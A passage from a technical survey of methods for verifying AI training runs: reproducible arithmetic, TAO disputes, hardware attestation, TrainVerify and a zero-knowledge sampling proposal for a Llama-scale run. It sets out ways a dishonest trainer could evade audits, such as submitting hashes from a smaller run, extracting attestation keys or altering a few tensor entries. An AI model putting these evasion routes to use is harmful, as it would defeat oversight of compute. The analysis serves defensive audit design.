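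The overhead is lower for large matrices, though Arun and colleagues report it inconsistently. They put it at under 30 percent on various GPUs in their introduction and at 30 to 60 percent in a later passage, while their benchmarks show about 35 percent on a T4 GPU and 60 to 70 percent on an RTX 3090. Training a 1-billion-weight Llama model took 67 percent longer on an A100, which they round to about 60 percent, and 374 percent longer on the smaller T4. LoRA fine-tuning of an 8-billion-weight model took 126 percent longer.

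All these figures compare RepOps with ordinary 32-bit training on a single GPU. A trainer who would otherwise use 16-bit numbers also loses the speed advantage of 16-bit arithmetic. The fivefold compute of Open-1B's reproducible training gives a better idea of the total overhead.

A referee who has to check only one operator could emulate the trainer's GPU, which would let the trainer keep its fast software. *Hawkeye* reproduces the matrix products of Nvidia GPUs exactly on an ordinary processor, including those in 16-bit and 8-bit formats. It worked out the order in which the GPU's matrix units add and where they round by feeding them carefully chosen numbers. In its tests, every 4,096-by-4,096 product matched. Order and rounding can change even a small sum. For one pair of four-number lists, an L40S returns a product of 0 and an A100 returns 0.002. The referee has to know which GPU the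 trainer used and how the software split up the sum. Emulating single operators this way is practical, but an ordinary processor is far too slow to repeat a large run.

The party who repeats the run could instead use the same kind of GPU and the same software as the trainer. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) shows that this gives identical bits when a trained language model processes text, if the batch size is also the same. The exceptions were a few kernels in which parallel threads add to the same number in whatever order they finish. Cankaya also cites DeepSeek's report on its V4 models, which describes deterministic kernels with minimal overhead. This suggests that exact matching could require much less overhead than RepOps adds. However, Cankaya tested only inference, so the results do not cover the backward pass or the summing of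 gradients across thousands of GPUs.

### TAO: disputes with a tolerance

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) instead allows honest results to differ. A provider runs a model on any suitable GPU and commits to the input and output. A challenger who repeats the computation can start a dispute if its result differs by more than rounding could cause. The provider and challenger then divide the model's graph into parts, find the first part whose output differs too much, and divide that part again until a single operator remains.

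Blockchain systems for ordinary programs continue such a search down to a single processor instruction. Yao and colleagues say this does not work for neural networks for two reasons. First, the referee in those systems runs the disputed instruction on a simulated processor, and existing simulators cannot step through a GPU kernel. Second, two honest GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order, so their intermediate sums can differ even when neither has made an error. For a whole operator, both GPUs should produce the same tensor apart from rounding, whichever kernels they used. The tested models had between 1,000 and 5,000 operators, and repeatedly halving the graph took 11 to 13 rounds.

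Each operator has two limits on how far honest results may differ. The theoretical bound follows from the rules of floating-point arithmetic and applies to each number in the output. If a GPU adds n numbers one after another, the error is at most

γ · (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|), where γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u)

Here u is the largest relative error of a single rounding, about 0.00000006 for 32-bit numbers. For 4,096 numbers whose absolute values add up to 1,000, the error can be at most 0.244. This worst case assumes that all the rounding errors have the same sign. If they are independent, they partly cancel, and the bound grows with the square root of n. Yao and colleagues use a bound that, assuming independence, holds with at least 99.93 percent probability and is about 0.015 in this example.

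To set the empirical threshold, Yao and colleagues ran each model on 50 inputs and four types of GPU, and recorded how far each operator's outputs differed between GPUs. They took the largest value at each of many percentiles and multiplied it by three, the same safety factor that *OVIG* uses for gradients. For language models, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds.

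The challenger chooses which limit to apply to the disputed operator. The theoretical bound requires no trust in other parties and quickly exposes large deviations, such as those caused by a provider using a different model or undeclared lower precision. If the output lies within that bound, a committee reruns the operator and votes on whether the output meets the empirical threshold. This tighter check therefore depends on an honest majority of the committee.

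On Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, the provider's settings for TAO added 0.3 percent to the running time. Yao and colleagues measured this by comparing PyTorch's deterministic and ordinary settings in 32-bit arithmetic, so the figure excludes the challenger's work. A challenger first had to repeat the computation, and settling a dispute then took a further 0.39 to 1.24 times the work of a forward pass.

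Yao and colleagues also tested whether a provider who knew the limits could stay within them and still change the model's prediction. The table gives the highest success rate for any group of targets.

| Limit | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical thresholds, even when relaxed threefold | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Theoretical bounds, probabilistic | 0% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Theoretical bounds, worst case | 58.6% | 0% | 12.6% |

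Honest providers triggered no disputes in 1,000 test inputs per model. The attack success rates support using the committee for language models, since the check that needs no trust still lets a small share of attacks through.

### What training would add to TAO

All of these tests concern inference. Yao and colleagues say that TAO extends naturally to training if the parties first search for the disputed step and then for the operator within it, as in Verde. The tolerance complicates this because numerical differences build up over a whole training run, even though Yao and colleagues found that they did not grow systematically from the first operator to the last in a single forward pass. If a challenger repeated the run from the beginning, their results would eventually differ from the trainer's by more than any useful threshold, even if the trainer had done nothing wrong.

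Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* makes the same objection to another tolerance-based method, which compares approximate hashes. The challenger could avoid the problem by restarting each step or short segment from the trainer's recorded state. The trainer would then have to store or reproduce all those states, and the challenger would replay segments as in Proof-of-Learning, but with a finer way of judging disagreements. As in that scheme, a dishonest trainer could try to accumulate permitted changes across segments. Yao and colleagues tested only whether such changes can flip a single prediction.

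The limits would need new work to cover training, which includes backward and optimizer operators. Thresholds set at the start of a run may not suit its end, when the weights and gradients have different magnitudes. The theoretical bounds also assume standard rounding, but large runs use 16-bit matrix units whose internal rounding differs between GPU designs.

### Who could repeat a secret run?

The three schemes record and judge different units, but each depends on someone repeating the entire computation.

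| | Rounding logs | Verde | TAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the trainer or provider records | Hashes of the weights at intervals, and a rounding log for every step | N checkpoints, with finer records during a dispute | A commitment to the input and output, with records of parts during a dispute |
| What the other party repeats | The whole training run | The whole training run | The whole forward pass |
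| What the judge, referee or committee recomputes | The steps between two hashes | At most one operator | One operator |
| How honest results match | Exactly, with help from the log | Exactly, through a fixed order of sums | Within a tolerance |

A client can easily hire a second firm to audit a small fine-tuning job. Srivastava and colleagues imagine two competing providers auditing each other, and their scheme requires only one honest auditor among those the client consults, which is weaker than requiring an honest majority. Finding even one such auditor is much harder if the run costs hundreds of millions of dollars and the trainer wants to keep it secret.

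Suppose the original run costs $200 million. An exact repetition costs at least another $200 million, and both parties must use reproducible arithmetic. If reproducible arithmetic multiplied the cost of each run by five, as it did for Open-1B, the two runs together would cost $2 billion. An auditor with a tenth of the trainer's chips would also need two and a half years to repeat a three-month run, and the client could not treat the lack of a challenge as approval until then.

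A challenger also needs a reason to pay for repeating the training run. In the scheme by Yao and colleagues, a successful challenger receives part of the penalty. If the share is half, the penalty must exceed $400 million for the challenger to profit from a $200 million repetition, even when the challenger already knows that the trainer cheated. If only one run in twenty is dishonest, a challenger who checks them all needs a penalty of $8 billion to break even. The better the scheme deters cheating, the less a challenger can expect to earn. A fixed auditing fee would solve this problem, but the client or a government would have to pay it for every run.

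Secrecy rules out most of the parties who could repeat the run, because an auditor would need the code, the data and all the settings, and would end up with the finished model. A rival developer has the chips and the expertise, but the trainer would be least willing to share all this with a rival. The objection is even stronger in an agreement between rival states, the setting that Cankaya considers. A second team inside the trainer's company could keep the secrets, but it would have a strong incentive to confirm the first team's result. Arun and colleagues also warn that faults can be correlated, for example when two trainers use the same data centre.

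The most plausible candidate for an honest repeater is a government laboratory with a legal right to the records and a cluster of similar size. It could repeat an occasional, especially important run, but doing so routinely would bring back the cost that Choi and colleagues warned about. Yao and colleagues limit their method to open models and to regulated settings in which authorized parties can repeat the computation. It is therefore unrealistic to assume an honest repeater for a secret frontier run without public funding and compulsory access. If nobody has repeated the run, a lack of objections is not evidence that the trainer was honest.

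Gensyn proposes a less expensive check: a second party reruns one randomly chosen interval between checkpoints, and a large penalty deters cheating. With 100 intervals, the second party repeats 1 percent of the run, and a trainer who cheats in one interval escapes 99 percent of the time. To deter a trainer who cheats for profit, the penalty must therefore be more than 100 times the gain. Even a penalty that large may not deter a trainer determined to hide forbidden training. Gensyn already uses Verde in Judge, its system for verifying model evaluations, but this does not test Verde on long training runs.

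Under this arrangement the evidence comes from random sampling, and the dispute search has the narrower purpose of settling disagreements over failed replays. When an auditor reports that a replay failed, the trainer may claim that the auditor made a mistake, and an outsider cannot tell who is right. If both can reproduce the same bits, the search narrows their disagreement to one operator. A court or a neutral laboratory can then settle it without repeating the segment or receiving the whole model or dataset. This protects the trainer from a false accusation and lets the auditor prove a justified one.

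## GPU kernels and whole jobs attested by hardware

Replay, zero-knowledge proofs and disputes all require computation beyond the training itself. Hardware attestation avoids most of it. Its signed statement can cover a single GPU kernel or all the software in a training job.

### What a signed statement establishes

In data-centre processors with Intel's TDX technology, the trusted execution environment (TEE) is a whole virtual machine, which the processor shields from the rest of the computer. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, describe how attestation works there:

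1. When the virtual machine starts, Intel's TDX module hashes the software that the host loads into it.
2. The auditor sends a fresh random number, so that the trainer cannot reuse an old attestation.
3. The software inside adds this number and any other data it wants to report, such as the hash of a file.
4. The processor authenticates the combination with a secret key, and a special Intel program signs it for outsiders.
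5. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software it approved.

A valid signature shows that a genuine processor loaded the approved software. The results could still be wrong, because a faulty chip would sign the same statement. The signature also does not identify the training data, because a program that reads its texts from a disk has the same hash whatever the disk contains.

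The signed hashes also describe only what was present at loading. Chantasantitam and colleagues point out that an attacker who exploits a flaw in a library such as PyTorch can later replace the weights or redirect the program without changing the attestation. This matters more in an audit than in cloud computing, where a TEE protects the job's owner from the machine's owner. The trainer being audited may be both, and could deliberately leave a flaw in its own program. If the program loads more scripts while it runs, the trainer could make the same changes without needing a flaw. The auditor therefore has to approve everything the virtual machine can execute.

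### Single kernels: SAGE and WarpGuard

A GPU runs whatever kernel the main processor sends it. The two systems that check individual kernels work mostly in software, because the GPUs they target have no TEE of their own.

*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) attests kernels on Nvidia's A100 using a small checking program on the GPU, which must first pass a test itself. A verifier in a TEE on the same computer's main processor sends random numbers, and the checking program uses them to compute a checksum of its own instructions. If someone has altered the program, the checksum is wrong or late. The program occupies all of the GPU's cores and registers (its fastest storage) to leave no room for hidden work. Extra instructions that need a register push other values into slower memory, where access takes 30 clock cycles instead of 4. If the checksum is correct and on time, the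 program hashes the user's kernel, sets up a secret key with the verifier and starts the kernel.

Because the test depends on timing, the verifier has to know the GPU's exact model, number of cores and clock speed. A trainer who owned the machine could try to run the GPU faster than declared and use the time gained to forge the checksum. Ivanov and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the operating system, but they trust the GPU driver, which their prototype leaves outside the TEE. An auditor cannot trust a driver on the trainer's machine.

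*WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) classifies SAGE as a load-time check. Ivanov and colleagues claim that the kernel also executes untampered, because the GPU then accepts only commands authenticated with the secret key. But an attacker can still divert an unmodified kernel to different code. *WarpGuard* cites an attack by Guo and colleagues that does this with oversized input, which overwrites a return address in GPU memory.

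WarpGuard therefore logs each kernel launch during the run, recording a sequence number, a fingerprint of the kernel, the number and arrangement of its threads, and the place in the main program that launched it. A policy lists the permitted kernels and launch settings for each such place. This catches a trainer who replaces one approved kernel with another, which a list of approved kernels alone would miss. WarpGuard can also record the path each kernel takes through its code. GPU threads run in groups of 32, called warps, and the active threads in a warp execute the same instruction, so one record per warp is enough unless its threads take different branches.

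Lindenmeier and colleagues tested WarpGuard on an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer with 8 gigabytes of memory. The table gives the running time as a multiple of normal.

| Programs | Recording each function entered | Recording each block of instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Eight trained networks, mostly for images | 1.9 to 6.9 | 15.5 to 120 |
| Scientific benchmark programs | 1.2 to 113 (mean 26.7) | 2.4 to 128 (mean 39.3) |

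Most of the overhead comes from the general-purpose tools that insert the recording instructions, so hardware support could reduce it considerably. However, WarpGuard is designed for robots and similar devices, and its tests didn't include training, a second GPU or a network. In the prototype, a person has to compare the launch log with the policy. WarpGuard also can't handle kernels that software such as PyTorch sometimes generates during the run.

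WarpGuard would need a different basis of trust for an audit, because it assumes that the operating system, the GPU driver and Nvidia's runtime software can be trusted, and a trainer controls all three on its own machine. The fingerprint is also weak. The prototype hashes the position and operation code of each instruction with FNV-1a, a fast 64-bit hash that was not designed to resist deliberate collisions. If the operation code leaves out constants, a trainer could change a factor from 0.5 to 0.6 without changing the fingerprint. Lindenmeier and colleagues state elsewhere that the hash covers all instruction bytes, so their description is inconsistent.

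A log of launches alone would be fairly small. If each of Open-1B's micro-batches takes 3,000 launches, 85,000 steps of 288 micro-batches each would produce about 73 billion records, or roughly 3.7 terabytes at 50 bytes per record. An auditor could use the log to estimate how much computation took place, but could learn almost nothing about the data from it, because the same kernels run with the same settings whether the dataset is declared or forbidden.

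### A whole job on data-centre GPUs

Newer data-centre GPUs, such as Nvidia's H100 and B200, have their own TEE, which works with a protected virtual machine on the main processor. The machines attest the complete software environment once, when the job starts, so the signatures add almost no overhead to a weeks-long run. The overhead comes from protecting data during the run. Only the inside of the processor and GPU packages is treated as secure, so the devices have to encrypt and authenticate everything they send each other.

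Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, estimated how this affects training speed. In data-parallel training, every GPU holds a copy of the model, and the GPUs usually add up their gradients in a ring, with each GPU repeatedly passing a piece of the gradients to its neighbour. With n GPUs this takes 2(n − 1) rounds, and in each round every GPU encrypts one piece and decrypts another. The software also splits a large model's gradients into k groups so it can send some while still computing others. Each GPU therefore performs a total of 4 · k · (n − 1) encryptions and decryptions per step.

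| | ResNet-50 (image classifier) | GPT-2-XL (language model) |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of gradients per step | 5 | 142 |
| Encryptions and decryptions per step with four GPUs | 60 | 1,704 |
| Time per step with four GPUs, as a multiple of normal | 3.29 | 41.6 |

Across the six models tested, protected runs took an average of 8.68 times as long as normal with four GPUs and about 16 times as long with eight. Much of this overhead can be avoided by sending data in fewer, larger groups, which reduced the time for GPT-2-XL on four GPUs to 3.03 times normal. The exact value is uncertain, because Lee and colleagues also report that this change made the protected run 7.31 times faster, which would leave it at 5.7 times normal. When they instead divided GPT-2-XL's weights between two GPUs, protection added only 21 percent to the run time.

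The GPT-2-XL test is also an unfavourable case because each GPU processed only one text per step, while the volume of gradients depends on the size of the model, not on the amount of text. If each GPU computed for 100 times as long between exchanges, the extra time in the tuned version would be about 2 percent of the total. This saving would not apply to runs that split individual layers across GPUs, because those GPUs also exchange intermediate values, whose volume grows with the batch size.

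These figures come from encryption kernels that Lee and colleagues wrote themselves, because Nvidia had documented how several GPUs could work within one protected virtual machine but had not yet released the drivers. On a single H100, their version came within 16 percent of the real TEE's running time, but they had no real encrypted link between GPUs to compare it with. GPU TEEs also could not yet use dedicated encryption hardware on the connection to the main processor. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, likewise say their GPU-based checks will gain hardware attestation only with Intel's planned TDX Connect, which extends a virtual machine's protection to attached devices. Newer drivers and chips may perform much better.

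Larger clusters add another bottleneck. A job on more than eight GPUs usually spans several servers, each with its own virtual machine, and the gradients have to pass through the main processors. Nvidia puts the encryption speed of a main processor at 4 gigabytes per second, so encrypting 6 gigabytes of gradients once would take 1.5 seconds. With eight GPUs per server, a job on 8,192 GPUs would also involve 1,024 virtual machines, so "one attestation per job" is a simplification. The auditor would have to check every virtual machine and make sure they exchanged gradients only with one another.

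### Tying the data, the program and the model together

An attestation is much more useful if the training program hashes its dataset at the start and its final weights at the end, and adds both hashes to the signed statement. The attestation then links a particular program, dataset and model. Chantasantitam and colleagues describe several such systems. Laminator attests properties of classifiers with SGX, an older Intel TEE, and PAL\*M does the same for large generative models on GPUs with a TEE. Atlas attests each transformation of a model or dataset, from data collection to deployment.

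A dataset's hash does not reveal its contents, but a TEE can also run an approved search program on the same files and sign the result. The auditor could then learn, without receiving the texts, that a benchmark's questions do not appear in the dataset.

Hashing at this scale used to be slow. Spoczynski and Melara estimate that an ordinary processor needs several minutes for a 100-gigabyte model. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, hash models and datasets on the GPU as they load, up to 269 times faster for models and 180 times faster for datasets than on a main processor. One of their methods, lattice hashing, also suits shuffled training data. It hashes every item separately and adds the results, so the order makes no difference:

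hash(A and B together) = hash(A) + hash(B)

An auditor could add up the hashes of all the batches in an epoch and compare the sum with the hash of the declared dataset. Sentry protects an honest user from files that someone else has tampered with. It does not check what the user does with the files, so an auditor would have to run Sentry inside a TEE along with the training program.

Even then, the final hash could belong to weights that some other part of the software wrote. Chantasantitam and colleagues address this with EVOLVE, which ties an output to the operation that produced it. At compile time, EVOLVE redirects the program's indirect function calls and its memory writes (except those to temporary local variables) through a monitor in the virtual machine's firmware. When the auditor requests an operation, such as running a particular model, the monitor lets only that operation write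 to the output area and records any attempt by other code to do so. The signed report contains the input, the output and four flags, which show whether the operation started, whether it finished, whether it broke the rules for writes, and whether it broke the rules for calls.

The tests ran small decision trees and neural networks, the largest of them 29 megabytes, on a CPU. With EVOLVE, requests took an average of 1.07 times as long as normal for the trees and 2.13 times as long for the networks. Each monitored write took about half a microsecond. At that rate, writing Open-1B's 1.6 billion weights one at a time would take 13 minutes, while an entire training step on the cluster takes about 22 seconds. The monitor also can't track what a GPU writes to its own memory, so EVOLVE can't yet attest GPU training.

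### Attested code can be wrong code

A signature over a program is only as useful as the auditor's understanding of that program. The declared model may fit on a few pages of mathematics, but the program that trains it on thousands of GPUs also has to split tensors, move the pieces around and combine the results. If the program leaves out one addition, some layers may receive the wrong gradients while the run appears normal, and the attestation would still be valid. In *TrainVerify*, Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025) counted 79 errors of this general kind in the development records of three training systems.

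TrainVerify checks the distributed plan before training starts. It compares the model as written for a single device with the plan for the cluster, both represented as graphs of operators that cover a full training step. It replaces the numbers in the tensors with unknowns and uses a solver, a program for logical and algebraic problems, to check whether any inputs would make the two graphs produce different outputs.

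Suppose the model computes a₁·b₁ + a₂·b₂. In the cluster's plan, one GPU computes a₁·b₁, another computes a₂·b₂, and the two then add their results. The solver finds no values for which the plan's answer differs from the model's. If the plan leaves out the addition, the solver returns a counterexample, such as all four numbers set to 1, where the model gives 2 and each GPU gives 1.

A real model has far too many unknowns for this, so Lu and colleagues reduce the problem in two ways. They cut both graphs into matching stages and check the stages in parallel. They also shrink the tensors, since an operator such as matrix multiplication applies the same formula to every entry. A sum of 4,096 products can become a sum of two, but not a single product, which would leave no addition to check. They prove that, for the types of operator they consider, agreement at the reduced size implies agreement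 at full size.

| Model and number of weights | GPUs in the plan | Checking time |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 512 | 0.2 hours |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 512 | 2.4 hours |
| Llama 3, 405 billion | 8,192 | 8 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3, 16 billion | 128 | 0.4 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3, 236 billion | 512 | 2.4 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | 2,048 | 9 hours |

The checks ran on one server with 32 processor cores and 1.34 terabytes of memory. TrainVerify also caught all 14 known errors that Lu and colleagues reproduced, each within a minute. It can handle models this large because it examines the plan for one step and does none of the training.

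The result connects the declared model to the distributed plan, but the auditor still has to connect the plan to what ran. The auditor could build the program from the verified plan and compare its hash with the attested one. The proof covers exact real numbers, not rounding, and assumes that the kernels and communication libraries work as described. It also reduces the optimizer to a simple update, so an error inside Adam could go unnoticed.

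Some plans deliberately approximate the model, for example by limiting how far a cluster sends its data. TrainVerify lets the user replace the approximate part with an exact version for the check, so the code that runs differs from the code that passed. A dishonest trainer could exploit this by labeling an unwanted change as an approximation. An auditor should therefore examine every replacement.

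### Who has to trust the chip maker

If the trainer and the auditor both trust the chip maker, the case for attesting the whole job is strong. The evidence covers every step, the trainer can use its normal number formats, and the auditor needs neither a GPU cluster nor access to the weights. Even the tuned GPT-2-XL test on four GPUs had a smaller overhead than Open-1B, which needed five times the compute to make training reproducible. Zero-knowledge proofs take far more computation than either. A client who hires a cloud firm to fine-tune a model will usually trust the chip maker, because both companies already depend on its products.

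Rival states may not share this trust. Every signature traces back to keys that the chip maker created or certified. Suppose all the chips come from companies in state A. When A trains a model, an auditor from B has to trust that A's government has not ordered the manufacturer to certify a false key or build in a backdoor. When B trains a model on the same chips, an auditor from A can trust the manufacturer, but B holds the hardware and can try to extract the keys. B may also fear that the chips will leak its secrets to A. Buying the chips from B's companies would only reverse these positions. The same objection applies to Shavit's proposal for chips that log snapshots of the weights.

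Research on TEEs gives little reassurance that hardware secrets are safe from extraction. Lee and colleagues allow for an attacker who taps the cables but assume that nobody can tamper with the GPU package, while Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks entirely. These assumptions are reasonable for a cloud customer, but a state would have years and a well-equipped laboratory to attack the hardware. Ivanov and colleagues designed SAGE partly because attackers have extracted hardware secrets before. Their checksum needs no secret built into the GPU, but the verifier in their prototype runs in Intel's SGX, so the auditor still has to trust a chip maker.

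If one signature covers a whole job, one stolen key lets the trainer attest a run that never took place. Signing each kernel would not help, because the same key would sign all the kernels. The auditor needs evidence that doesn't depend on the trainer's chips, and the most direct way to get it is to replay a few random steps on its own hardware. For the replays alone, it could also use a TEE that both sides accept. Replays would probably miss cheating confined to a few steps, and to catch that, the auditor would still depend on the chip maker and on the physical security of the machines.

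## Sampled tensor values in a frontier pre-training run: the 2026 zero-knowledge proposal

An auditor that distrusts the trainer's chips can replay random training steps on its own hardware, but it needs to see the weights and the data to do so. Zero-knowledge proofs keep both secret, but for training that changes all the weights, they have only been applied to networks with around 10 million weights. In June 2026, Peigné and colleagues proposed combining the two approaches. The trainer reruns the steps that the auditor picks and proves in zero knowledge that a random sample of the resulting numbers is correct. The design is for pre-training, the long first phase in which a language model learns from general text. The cost estimates are for Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights in 126 layers.

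The proposal uses a different unit at each stage of the audit. The trainer records whole tensors, the auditor challenges a step, a layer or an operator, and the proof covers individual tensor entries, down to the multiply-adds that produce them. Nobody has built the full system, so most of the overhead figures are estimates.

### Records before and during the run

Before training, the trainer writes a complete specification of one training step. It lists the operators in every layer, the number formats, the order of additions, the optimizer, the seed for the data order and how the GPUs exchange data. The trainer combines a hash of this specification with the Merkle roots of the dataset and the initial weights, and publishes the result.

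In the new design, a single public program checks every model and reads the specification as a secret input, so the auditor never sees it. With earlier proofs of training, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), the training procedure is effectively public, because the proof or the checking algorithm encodes it. The new design also lets experts examine one program instead of a new set of equations for each architecture. The auditor learns that the trainer followed some fixed specification, but can infer little about it except the number of layers and the approximate size of the model.

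At every training step, the GPUs hash six tensors per layer: the layer's input and output, the output of its attention part, and the queries, keys and values from which attention computes how strongly each token influences the others. For a text of 2,048 tokens, the layer input has 2,048 × 16,384 entries and takes up 67 megabytes. The six tensors total about 275 megabytes per layer, or 35 gigabytes for the whole model. The trainer builds a Merkle tree over each tensor and adds the roots to a chain of hashes.

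The trainer can then delete the tensors, because it can recompute them from the weights. It keeps the weights from the last 100 steps, which take up 81 terabytes at 810 gigabytes per step. The recomputed tensors have to match the originals bit for bit, since any difference would change the hash.

### Proving one entry of a tensor

When the auditor challenges a step, the trainer loads the stored weights, reruns the step on its GPUs and rebuilds the Merkle trees. The auditor picks entries at random. The trainer then proves each entry with a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a proof system that shows that a given program ran correctly. For one entry of a matrix product, the program does the following:

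1. It checks that the row of inputs and the column of weights behind this entry belong to the committed tensors.
2. It multiplies and adds them in the specified order and compares the result with the committed output.
3. If an activation function such as ReLU follows, it looks up the result in a table of all 65,536 possible 16-bit inputs.

Suppose the inputs are 2 and 3 and the weights are 0.5 and −0.25. The output must be 2 × 0.5 + 3 × (−0.25) = 0.25. A trainer that committed to any other value cannot produce a valid proof. In the 405-billion-weight model, such a sum typically has 16,384 terms.

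The proof system still calculates with whole numbers, which it uses to represent the GPU's floating-point arithmetic. It splits each number into a sign, an exponent and significant digits. In bfloat16, 1.5 is 192/128 × 2⁰ and 2.5 is 160/128 × 2¹. To check their product, the circuit multiplies 192 by 160 and adds the exponents, which gives 30,720/16,384 × 2¹, or 3.75. Further equations add this to the running sum and round the result to 32-bit precision. Peigné and colleagues estimate that each multiply-add takes about 90 equations. They plan similar components for square roots, divisions, exponentials and logarithms, at 200 to 250 equations each.

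In principle, this removes the mismatch between fixed-point proofs and floating-point training, but the estimate assumes that the GPU rounds to the nearest value after every addition. Nvidia's matrix units follow their own rounding rules, so each chip generation needs its own component. *Hawkeye* emulates these units exactly, which suggests that engineers could write such components, though the components may need more equations than the estimate assumes.

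The proof has to check entries one at a time because sumcheck, which tests a whole matrix product at one random point, requires exact arithmetic. A matrix product computed on a GPU contains rounding errors, so even a correct one would fail the test. Peigné and colleagues hope for a version that tolerates rounding, which could reduce the computation needed for the main proof by a factor of 10 to 100, but this is still an open problem.

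Modern attention kernels use the scores between tokens as soon as they compute them, without writing them to the GPU's main memory, so the trainer cannot hash the scores. To prove one entry of the attention output, the trainer has to redo the calculation over the whole text. The design therefore samples only 500 entries of an attention output, compared with 4,605 for an ordinary matrix product.

### Why the auditor needs a record of the network traffic

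The trainer supplies all these hashes, so it could use its cluster for a secret run, compute a smaller, harmless run elsewhere, and submit the hashes of the harmless run. It could then answer every challenge, because it did perform the harmless run.

The auditor therefore installs taps, which are passive devices that copy and hash traffic, on the cables between the servers. Training a large model takes many servers, which exchange weights, activations or gradients at every step. When the auditor samples a value that one server sent to another, the trainer must also prove that this value appears at the right place in the tap's record. In the example above, if the first server passes its output to a second, the recorded message must contain 0.25 at the position given in the specification.

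In the interim, the cluster could use programmable network cards that sign hashes of their own traffic. Peigné and colleagues consider these weaker than auditor-owned taps against an attacker who controls the firmware or the supply chain, and want the taps in any agreement that has to withstand a powerful adversary.

The taps use SHA-256, which hardware can compute at network speed. Proving SHA-256 takes about 7,500 equations for each basic operation, so the trainer hashes its own tensors with Poseidon, which takes about 75. A proof that links a tensor to the network record has to open both the SHA-256 and Poseidon trees.

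Nobody yet has a reliable way to match bytes on a cable to entries in a tensor. The order of the bytes depends on the settings of Nvidia's communication library, and the messages often contain partial sums that don't appear in any committed tensor. A modified library with a fixed, documented format could solve this, but someone would have to maintain it. There is also no open-source tap that hashes 400 gigabits per second. The security analysis assumes that nobody compromises the tap or colludes with its operators.

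### A proof at the start

The design has three kinds of proof. The trainer produces the first, the genesis proof, before the run begins. After the trainer has committed to its dataset, the auditor picks texts from it at random. The trainer runs one full training step on these texts from the initial weights, and proves that they belong to the dataset and that the step followed the specification. This shows that the declared procedure runs on the trainer's machines.

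The genesis proof does not show where the initial weights came from. A trainer could secretly train a model for months, commit to the result as its "initial" weights and pass every later check. Peigné and colleagues mention a future extension that would address this. Until it exists, the auditor could require initial weights derived from a public seed, as in Proof-of-Training-Data.

### Challenges during the run

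The second kind of proof answers a challenge about a particular step. To keep the trainer from predicting the challenges, the auditor commits to a secret random seed before training. Once the trainer's chain of hashes is complete, the auditor signs the last hash and reveals the seed, which determines the steps, layers and tensor entries to check. If the trainer cannot answer a challenge, the auditor must count this as a failure and never draw a replacement.

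The auditor can choose how much of a step to challenge. The table gives the estimated costs, assuming 1,024 GPUs at $2 per GPU-hour, and the number of challenges that Peigné and colleagues suggest for a run of 100,000 steps.

| What the auditor challenges | Proving time | Cost per challenge | Suggested number |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator | 20 seconds | $12 | 10,000 |
| The forward or backward pass of one layer | 1.8 minutes | $60 | 500 |
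| The same for six layers in a row | 11 minutes | $360 | 100 |
| A full step | 7 hours | $14,000 | 10 |

The whole programme would cost about $326,000, or 0.33 percent of a $100 million run. The trainer can merge the proofs for the parts of a step into one file of about 200 kilobytes, which a laptop can check in milliseconds.

### Standing claims, such as a compute ceiling

For the third kind, the trainer commits before training to a claim that must hold throughout the run. The claim could be a limit on total compute, the absence of reinforcement learning, or a maximum share of texts that a public classifier flags. Each step proof then also shows that the claim still holds.

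The proof carries a running total of compute. Peigné and colleagues put the Llama run at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so with 100,000 steps, each step adds 3.8 × 10²⁰. If the trainer had committed to a ceiling of 10²⁵, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, the total would pass it at step 26,316, and the trainer could not produce a valid proof for that step or any later one.

Because the specification fixes the work per step, the total is just the number of steps times a constant. The hard part is showing that the trainer did no more than it declared. It could understate its compute in several ways:

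- If the model is wider than declared, its weight matrices have the wrong shape, so the committed Merkle tree doesn't match the specification.
- If the model has extra layers, the gradients that reach the last declared layer are wrong, and the servers exchange more data than they should.
- If the trainer uses extra data, some steps contain texts that are not in the committed dataset.
- If the trainer runs extra steps, the taps record more rounds of communication than the chain has entries.

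To detect undeclared training data, the auditor checks the inputs of randomly chosen steps. If the trainer used α times the declared amount, each check has a 1/α chance of landing on a declared batch, so Q checks detect the cheating with probability 1 − α^(−Q). Detecting it with 99 percent probability takes 7 checks if the trainer used twice the declared data, 49 if it used 10 percent more, and 463 if it used 1 percent more.

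Peigné and colleagues estimate that an audit that checks only a ceiling on training compute would cost $15,000 to $25,000, much less than a general audit. But the first three checks work only if the trainer hashes what its cluster actually computed. If the trainer submits hashes from a separate, smaller run, the auditor has to rely on the taps. The ceiling also covers only compute used after the commitment to the initial weights, and only on machines the auditor watches.

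### What a sample of a tensor can catch

The sampling formula for steps also applies to the entries of a tensor. Peigné and colleagues chose 4,605 samples to make the chance of missing errors that affect 1 percent of entries about 1 in 10²⁰. The table shows the formula's results for a tensor of 2,048 × 16,384 entries (about 33.6 million).

| Wrong entries | Share of the tensor | Chance of detection with 4,605 samples | With 500 samples, as for attention |
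|---|---|---|---|
| 335,544 | 1% | practically certain | 99.3% |
| 33,554 | 0.1% | 99% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.003% | 13% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 0.000003% | 0.014% | 0.0015% |

An auditor who samples a tensor's entries will almost certainly detect widespread changes. If the trainer uses lower precision, another activation function or different weights, most of the entries will change. But if the trainer deliberately changes only a few entries, the auditor will probably miss them. To be 99 percent sure of finding a single wrong entry, the auditor would have to check 99 percent of the tensor.

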